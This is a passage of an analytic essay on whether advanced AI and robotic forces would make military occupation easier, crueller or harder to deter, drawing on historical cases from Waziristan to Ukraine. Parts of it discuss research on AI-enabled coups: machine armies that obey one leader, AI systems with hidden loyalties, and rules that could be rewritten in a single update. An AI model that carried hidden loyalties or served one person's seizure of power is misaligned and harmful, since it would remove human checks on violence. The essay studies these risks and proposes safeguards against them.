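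The drones weakened these groups without putting anyone in control of the territory. In 2014 the Pakistani army sent in ground troops, and about a million people fled. The drone campaign is good evidence that precise strikes can reduce attacks without a visible surge in recruits. It is weaker evidence that an occupier could govern this way, because the United States was not trying to collect taxes or keep order in Waziristan.

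### Soldiers' deaths and public opinion

Mack thought that soldiers' deaths mattered mainly through their political effect at home. Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that voters also limit how cruel the war can be, and that democracies lose because they cannot escalate to the brutality that would bring victory. The government depends on society for soldiers, and an educated middle class objects both to the deaths of its sons and to what they are doing abroad. Holding back to spare civilians gets more soldiers killed, but protecting the soldiers with heavier firepower increases moral opposition.

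Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon, one of Merom's cases, ended largely because of soldiers' deaths. In 1997 two helicopters carrying troops there collided, killing 73. Soldiers' mothers then founded Four Mothers, a movement for withdrawal. Ehud Barak promised during the 1999 election campaign to bring the troops home, and did so the following year.

An army of machines would free a government from Merom's dilemma, and the government could then use either less violence or more. Robots would hold their fire when a target was uncertain, and they would not take revenge for losses. The American company that killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in March 1968 had lost men to mines and booby traps in the weeks before. But a government could also use as much firepower as it liked without soldiers' mothers organising against it.

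Moral objections would remain, and some people protest against wars even when none of their own soldiers die. But they have to know what is happening, and an occupier that controlled the telephone network and had few soldiers on the ground could hide a massacre for longer. The machines would record everything they did, but the government would own the recordings.

### Soldiers who refuse orders

During the My Lai massacre, an American helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the troops if they attacked the villagers. Another soldier, Ronald Ridenhour, heard about the massacre from men who had been there. A year later he wrote letters to Congress and the Pentagon that led to an investigation. If the force had been made up of obedient machines, no one in it would have intervened as Thompson did or told Ridenhour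 about the killings.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines this problem within a country's own government. It warns that AI systems much more capable than those of 2025 could obey one leader and replace the soldiers, officials and workers that even dictators depend on. In one of its scenarios, an army rushes robots into service during a crisis. Developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict.

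Soldiers' unwillingness to kill has not reliably protected occupied peoples. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre of Jews, in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it. The battalion went on to kill tens of thousands of people. Replacing soldiers with machines may therefore remove less protection from occupied peoples than from a country's own citizens, whom soldiers are more reluctant to shoot.

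Soldiers who refuse orders have sometimes done more to disrupt an occupier's plans than to protect villagers. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Conscripts heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios telling them to disobey the generals, and many did. The revolt collapsed within days, and Algeria became independent the next year. If the generals had commanded an army of robots that obeyed only them, they could have held out for much longer.

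Forethought does not think machines have to be this obedient. It recommends that developers build in rules to follow the law, test whether systems keep to them, and look for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. A machine might even be better than a soldier at refusing orders. If its rules forbade it to fire on unarmed people, it would follow them even at night, after an ambush, or when a sergeant ordered it to fire.

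These safeguards would do less to protect people under foreign rule. Dividing command among ten officers protects them only if some of the officers object to what is happening, and all ten might support the occupation. The machines would follow the occupier's law, and the occupier's government could rewrite the rules for every machine in a single update, where it would once have had to find thousands of willing men. The protection would be strongest if changing the rules required the consent of a court or legislature that the army did not control, and if the change became public.

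### Law and other countries

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupier to deport people or to punish them for offences they did not commit. The effect of such legal limits depends on who applies them. American rules in South Vietnam required a local official to approve air strikes, but some gave blanket permission. Dell and Querubin cite a survey in which only 19% of American generals who had served there said that, before the My Lai massacre became public, troops had followed the rules carefully.

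Software could make such rules harder to evade, for example by blocking a weapon's release until a named official had approved that strike. It would also keep a record for investigators. But an official who wanted to approve every strike could do so faster than any province chief could during the Vietnam War.

The statistical evidence on whether human rights treaties restrain governments is mixed. Using one method, Zhukov found that 40% of governments bound by the main treaty on civil and political rights never reached the threshold at which repression starts to work, compared with 2% of other governments. Another method gave figures of 4% and 3%. Treaties may restrain governments, or the governments that sign them may already have been less willing to use extreme violence.

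Automation could also exempt some wars from existing legal limits. An American statute requires the president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the bombing of Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the American operations were not "hostilities", partly because American forces were in so little danger. That argument would be easier to make about an occupation carried out by robots.

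Other governments have sometimes stopped an occupier, but only when it suited them. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and a truth commission later estimated that the conflict caused at least 100,000 deaths. The United States supplied Indonesia with weapons for much of the occupation. In September 1999, after the Timorese voted for independence, militias backed by the Indonesian army burned much of the territory. The United States suspended military ties, and international lenders threatened to withhold money that Indonesia badly needed after a financial crisis. Within two weeks of the referendum result, Indonesia's president agreed to let in an Australian-led force.

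A decisive strategic advantage would weaken outside pressure more directly than any other limit on the occupier's violence. Domestic opinion could still restrain an occupier that had no rivals left and even one that no longer suffered military casualties, provided that its citizens could still vote and find out what their government was doing.

### Whether precision would make occupation milder

Zhukov describes violence as a substitute for information, which suggests how an occupier with good AI could become less brutal. Suppose it wants to punish 300 of the insurgents' supporters. If 25% of its arrests and strikes hit real supporters, it needs 1,200 arrests and strikes and harms 900 other people. If better intelligence raises that share to 75%, it needs only 400 and harms 100 other people.

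An occupier might be able to weaken resistance without frightening everyone. Even an occupier that cared nothing for civilians would have reason to prefer this, since each mistaken raid costs money and may produce a recruit for the insurgency.

The number of innocent people it harms is

innocent people harmed = number of arrests and strikes × (1 − precision)

At 75% precision, the occupier would harm 900 innocent people again only after 3,600 arrests and strikes, three times the original number. It might carry out that many if machines made each one easy and safe. American strikes in Somalia more than doubled after Maven arrived, although looser rules may have been the main cause. The occupier might also start to punish acts that earlier armies never noticed, such as giving a fighter a lift or sharing a banned song. Its precision would still be high in a narrow sense, because the people it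 punished would have done these things.

The governments in Zhukov's study often ended up with fewer killings and more control, a result he describes as "less violent, but also less free". After civil wars, they tended to have more secret police, more censorship and tighter limits on travel. An occupied people could likewise see little bloodshed but have no way to organise against its rulers.

To tell whether AI was making an occupation milder, researchers would need the total number of civilians killed, injured and wrongly detained, because the total could rise while the rate per strike fell. They would also need the occupier's rules from before and after it adopted the new systems. For example, officers might previously have been allowed to accept five civilian deaths in a strike on a commander. If the government lowered that limit to one as weapons improved, it would be using precision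 to spare people, but if it kept the limit at five and expanded the list of permitted targets, it would be using precision to attack more people.

The effect on resistance would take longer to measure. A fall in attacks within 90 days could come from fear, as it may have in Chechnya. Researchers could compare families that had lost an innocent member with similar families that had not, counting how many sons from each group joined the insurgents over several years. They would have to protect the answers from the occupier, whose software could use them to identify suspects.

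## Whether the prospect of resistance deters an invasion

A resistance can inflict losses on an occupier, but only after the population has suffered the invasion. Hundreds of thousands of Algerians had died by the time France gave up Algeria. A threatened population would be far better off if the attacker foresaw those losses and did not invade. Whether that happens depends on what the attacker's leaders believe before the war, and their beliefs may have little to do with how hard the occupation would be.

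### A condition for attack

Suppose that leaders are confident of winning the conventional war. They attack if

V > W + q × C

where V is the value of the conquest to them, W the cost of the conventional war, q their own estimate of the chance of serious resistance afterwards, and C what that resistance would cost them. If V is 100, W is 30, q is 50% and C is 160, they expect to pay 110 for something worth 100, so they stay out.

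AI could reverse this decision by making resistance easier to suppress, or by making leaders think resistance is unlikely. The last column of the table assumes that the true chance of resistance is 50% in every row.

| | q | C | Expected cost | Decision | Average result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 160 | 110 | Stay out | 0 |
| AI halves the cost of resistance | 50% | 80 | 70 | Attack | Gain of 30 |
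| AI makes leaders overconfident | 25% | 160 | 70 | Attack | Loss of 10 |

The two attacks look equally attractive to the attacker beforehand. But when the attacker is overconfident, it loses on average, and the population suffers an invasion that leaders with accurate expectations would not have ordered.

Rearranging the condition shows that an attack is deterred when the leaders' estimate of q reaches (V − W) ÷ C. This threshold is 44% at the starting point and 88% once AI has halved C. If the leaders valued the conquest at 200, no estimate would be high enough, because even certain resistance would bring the total cost to only 190.

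### Two invaders who expected an easy occupation

In February 2003, less than a month before the United States invaded Iraq, General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that the occupation would probably need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called this estimate "wildly off the mark". Schmitt (2003) reported in *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size* that Pentagon officials were thinking of about 100,000. Wolfowitz argued that Iraq had no history of ethnic strife like Bosnia's, that Iraqis would welcome a force that left as soon as possible, and that even France would probably help to rebuild the country.

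Iraq had about 25 million people, so the disputed ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants would have required 500,000. RAND later found that officials had intended to cut the American force to between 30,000 and 40,000 by the autumn of 2003, but it eventually peaked at roughly 170,000. Several agencies had foreseen many of the problems, but senior policymakers tended to rely on optimistic assumptions instead of heeding the warnings.

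Scholars disagree about whether the insurgency in Iraq was bound to happen. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, argues that mistakes such as sending too few troops and disbanding the Iraqi army made the underlying problems much worse. RAND thinks the insurgency would have had less room to grow if American troops had imposed order at once, though it concedes that nobody can prove this. The chance of resistance therefore depends partly on what the invader does. A future attacker could persuade itself that it would avoid the American mistakes, and it might be right if it could put hundreds of thousands of patrol robots on the streets in the first week.

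Russia's leaders had survey data on Ukrainian attitudes before they invaded. The FSB, the Russian security service, commissioned polls across Ukraine in February 2022. Only 27% of respondents trusted the Ukrainian president's office and 40% said they would not defend Ukraine, according to *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI. About half of those who would not defend the country said they would "adapt and survive".

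A poll like this can mislead an invader even if everyone answers honestly. Resistance needs only a small minority, and 1% of 40 million people is 400,000. As the invasion began, RUSI also warned that the survey measured opinion before the shock of war, and that air attacks and military deaths often make people more determined to resist.

Russian planners expected little organised resistance and intended to occupy Kyiv within 72 hours, according to *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023). They relied on agents inside the Ukrainian state to paralyse it. Many of these agents had done small favours for money, often without knowing that Russia was behind the request, and they became unreliable once Russian tanks were on the way. The intelligence services had orders to prepare an occupation by a set date,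 and nobody had asked them to judge whether it would work.

*Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* (Miller and Belton, August 2022) reported that FSB polls had also shown large parts of the population ready to resist. Officials told Miller and Belton that the FSB had nevertheless sent the Kremlin reassuring assessments. Ukraine's security services have an interest in embarrassing the FSB, but Western officials confirmed key details, and Leonid Reshetnikov, a Russian foreign intelligence general, has since acknowledged "unjustified hopes".

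Ukraine is weaker evidence about insurgency than it first appears, because the regular army did most of the fighting that stopped Russia in 2022. Russia's worst error was therefore about W. In the territory it took, Russia found enough collaborators to run an administration, and armed resistance has stayed small. Russia's estimate of q may have been roughly right for the south but badly wrong for Kyiv.

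More accurate software might not have helped in either case, since both governments already had good reasons for doubt in their own files. An AI system could have shown the president those reasons, but that would have helped only if he had believed them. The system would also have produced a detailed plan for a short war if his staff had told it to assume one.

### Wars that did not happen

Iraq and Ukraine were both invaded. When leaders stay out of a country because they decide an occupation would not be worth the losses, there is no war to study, so a list of invasions makes the threat of resistance look like a weaker deterrent than it is.

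*Guerrilla Deterrence* (Telley, 2018), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, looked for a case in which open preparation for resistance had changed an attacker's decision and found none. It therefore used a population's visible capacity for mass protest as a substitute, and compared Soviet decisions about Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981. Czechs and Slovaks showed this capacity mainly after the invasion had begun. In Poland, which the Soviet Union did not invade, the independent trade union Solidarity had about ten million members and had already stopped the country with strikes.

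Besides protest, Moscow had to consider the war its army was fighting in Afghanistan and the Western sanctions its leaders feared. Telley concludes that the aggressor's freedom to act and the availability of outside sponsors mattered most, and that protest contributed if the defender also had some conventional forces. Moscow also had an alternative to invading, because Poland's own communist government imposed martial law and arrested Solidarity's leaders in December 1981. The prospect of resistance may have kept Soviet troops out, but Poland remained under Soviet influence.

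Switzerland may be another case where the prospect of resistance deterred an invasion. Germany drew up plans to invade it in 1940 but never carried them out, and The Strategist's *A 'Plan B' for the ADF* treats this as a test of such deterrence. The Swiss army had prepared to withdraw into the Alps and destroy the railway tunnels that linked Germany with Italy. But Germany was already getting Swiss machinery, credit and rail transit through trade and pressure, so it had less to gain from an invasion.

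### Why the threat is hard to convey

Any government threatened with invasion has a reason to claim that its people will fight to the end, whether or not they will. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that private information of this kind, which each side is tempted to misrepresent, is one of the main reasons rational states go to war. Delaney applies the argument to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and gives an example of bluffing in which the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over a parade several times so that observers would overestimate its fleet. A population's willingness to resist is much harder to verify than the size of an air fleet.

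Proof of preparation can also help the attacker. During the Cold War, the United States helped organise secret "stay-behind" networks in Western Europe that would have fought a Soviet occupation. Telley notes that these networks could contribute little to deterrence because they were secret. Publishing their members' names would have made the networks more convincing but also much easier to destroy.

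Ukraine publicised its plans to resist an occupation. It passed a law on national resistance in 2021, and before the invasion the defence website War on the Rocks described its resistance plans as "loudly choreographed" to deter Russia. Watling and colleagues found that Russia's plan for Kyiv allowed for resistance and assigned Chechen units to hunt down the likely organisers. The expectation of resistance thus changed how Russia meant to conduct the occupation but did not deter it from attempting one.

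The harm that resisters would suffer weakens the threat further. Suppose that living under occupation would do a population 40 units of harm, that fighting would do 90, and that fighting had a 50% chance of ending the occupation quickly. Fighting would then do 90 units of harm plus an expected 20 from continued occupation, or 110 in all, compared with 40 for submitting. An attacker who made this calculation would expect people to submit, even if their government had promised that they would resist.

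Each individual also has a reason to leave the danger of resisting to others, and an occupier that could punish selectively would strengthen that reason. Attackers have often relied too much on people staying out of the fight for this reason, because angry or grieving people do not always weigh the costs. But the defender can't easily prove in advance that its citizens will be that angry.

### How states try to make it credible

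Gene Sharp based his theory of non-cooperation on rulers' need for obedience, and in *Civilian-Based Defense* (1990) he turned the theory into a defence policy. He proposed that a whole society train in peacetime to refuse to cooperate with an invader. Civil servants would not carry out its orders, police would not arrest its opponents and workers would not run its industries. An attacker would see that it could not rule the country after seizing it.

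Lithuania came closest to trying Sharp's policy. In January 1991 fourteen people died when Soviet troops seized the television tower in Vilnius. Crowds stayed around the parliament, and the troops did not storm it. The following month parliament made non-cooperation the first line of defence if the Soviet Union occupied the country. Moscow's restraint also reflected divisions among its leaders and the gradual collapse of the state, so the case is modest evidence for the policy.

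Preparation for armed and unarmed resistance revived after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. According to *ROC(K) Solid Preparedness* (Fiala and Pettersson, 2020), the American special operations command in Europe had concluded that NATO's forces in the east could not defeat a major attack, and it worked with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to relearn stay-behind methods. The resulting planning guide, *Resistance Operating Concept (ROC)* (Fiala, Smith and Löfberg, 2020), recommends that a state authorise and organise its resistance before an invasion, as one layer of national defence. Legal authority gives the fighters a clear chain of command. A common vocabulary lets the United States and its partners plan together, according to the guide's main author (Military Times, *Less door kicking, more resistance*, 2021).

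Critics think the concept is vague about what countries should build. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Resilience* (2026), Duclos and Machiela argue that the concept treats resilience mostly as something a country acquires beforehand and often confuses it with the will to resist. They warn that governments could then spend money on the wrong things. For example, a town with generators and full warehouses may cope well with a blackout but still obey an occupier.

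The Baltic states combine resistance with conventional military strength. In 2018 the commander of Estonia's special forces said that Russian troops could reach Tallinn in two days but "will die in Tallinn". Lithuania announced in 2025 that it would teach more than 22,000 people, including 7,000 children, to build and fly drones by 2028. All three countries left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025. Estonia and Lithuania budgeted more than 5% of GDP for defence in 2026, mostly for weapons and soldiers, which suggests that their governments don't expect the threat of resistance alone to deter an invasion.

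Taiwan has moved in the same direction more recently. Its annual military exercise in July 2025 lasted ten days, the longest yet, and involved about 22,000 reservists alongside civil defence drills. That September the government published a handbook telling citizens to treat any announcement of Taiwan's surrender as false. Sweden gives its citizens similar advice. Such advice makes the threat of resistance somewhat more credible, because an attacker that captured the leaders could not count on a surrender order to end the fighting.

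Taiwan's position is harder than Lithuania's. It is an island, so a resistance would have no neighbouring country to shelter in or bring supplies from. China also regards Taiwan as its own territory and has made unification a central national goal. If that makes V high enough, even the certainty of resistance might not deter an invasion, although the prospect of heavy losses during the crossing might.

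No public evidence shows that any of these preparations has changed Russian or Chinese plans. Russia has not attacked the Baltic states, but they belong to NATO, and most of the Russian army has been busy in Ukraine. Telley cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's warning that governments readily credit themselves for an opponent's inaction. Captured or leaked plans would be better evidence. They could show that preparation had led planners to double the garrison they thought they needed, or to put off an invasion because they could not supply a garrison.

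### Deterring a much stronger AI power

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, whose holder is sure to succeed, from an "overwhelming" one, whose holder would also succeed while losing almost nothing. The prospect of resistance might deter a power with only a decisive advantage, because even a conquest that is sure to succeed may not be worth the losses, but it cannot deter a power with an overwhelming advantage, which would have almost no losses to weigh.

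Even where C is high, resistance can deter only annexation and direct rule. The term q × C drops out of the attacker's calculation for air strikes, sabotage of computer networks, blockades and economic pressure. A population fully prepared for guerrilla war could still have no way to resist a power that cut its undersea cables to force it to concede.

A hegemon may therefore choose between occupying a country and coercing it from outside. Suppose coercion would bring a net gain of 25. With AI halving the cost of resistance, occupation would bring 30, so the hegemon would occupy. If the defender's preparations raised C from 80 to 100, the gain from occupation would fall to 20 and coercion would be the better choice. The preparations would have prevented annexation even though occupation would still have brought a net gain, because they only need to make occupation less attractive than coercion,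 which is easier than making it ruinous.

Preparing a resistance takes years, and a power with very good AI could watch all of it. Long before it decided to attack, it might read stolen membership lists, follow phones to training sites and notice unusual purchases. Suppose each member of a secret group of ten has a 2% chance of exposure each year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody is exposed in five years is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%. If better surveillance raises the yearly risk to 10%, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A government could therefore believe it had a hidden resistance when the attacker had already identified its members.

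Open preparation by a large part of society would survive surveillance better than secret preparation. Finland has roughly 900,000 reservists in a population of 5.6 million. A stolen register would name about one person in six, too many to arrest on the first night without a very large force. Finland also rehearses the civilian side of defence, whereas most states lack a practical framework for doing so, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Bed-ROC-k for Total Defense*. Sharp's policy has a similar advantage, since a general strike requires little secrecy.

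An occupier that relies on automation might worry little about strikes and a great deal about armed groups, but armed groups are the part of the resistance most likely to be exposed before the war. The preparations that survive surveillance could therefore be the ones that deter such an occupier least.

Surveillance might also make a real threat of resistance more believable. An attacker that could read millions of private messages would detect bluffs, but it would have less reason to dismiss a population's genuine resolve as propaganda. It would still have to guess how that resolve would change after the first bombs fell.

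### Mazarr's case for resilience and restraint

Some proposals rely on threats of attack to keep the peace during the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

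In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr rejects threats to attack a rival's AI sites as a basis for stability between the United States and China. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no clear point at which a rival's progress would justify a war, so each side would watch the other in fear and might misread what it saw. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country absolute power over the others or give its rivals a good reason to strike first.

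Under the alternative, which Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would show restraint in using new capabilities. They would invest in intelligence on each other, and in their own AI so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, they would make their societies hard to cripple by protecting infrastructure, dispersing data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing people to cope with disruption. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become open war between the superpowers because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, and he wants to recreate that condition.

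For a smaller state, resilience avoids some weaknesses of threatening a guerrilla war. It raises W and lowers V, because an attacker gains less from cutting the power if it is restored within a day. It also helps against strikes and economic pressure, and it doesn't require the government to convince anyone that its citizens would accept years of suffering. But a small state could not by itself match a great power's investment in AI, so it would need allies that could.

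The dominant power's restraint is the more doubtful part. Delaney points out that if a country made a promise before gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the promise would be hard to enforce afterwards because no one could punish the country for breaking it. One possible remedy is to build the promise into the country's AI, so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

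Mazarr's proposal assumes that the leading countries stay close enough to retaliate against each other, so it is more useful for preventing an AI-dominant power from emerging than for living beside one. If one country pulled far ahead within a few months, its neighbours would still benefit from spare transformers and stockpiled supplies, but they would have to rely on its goodwill for the rest of their security.
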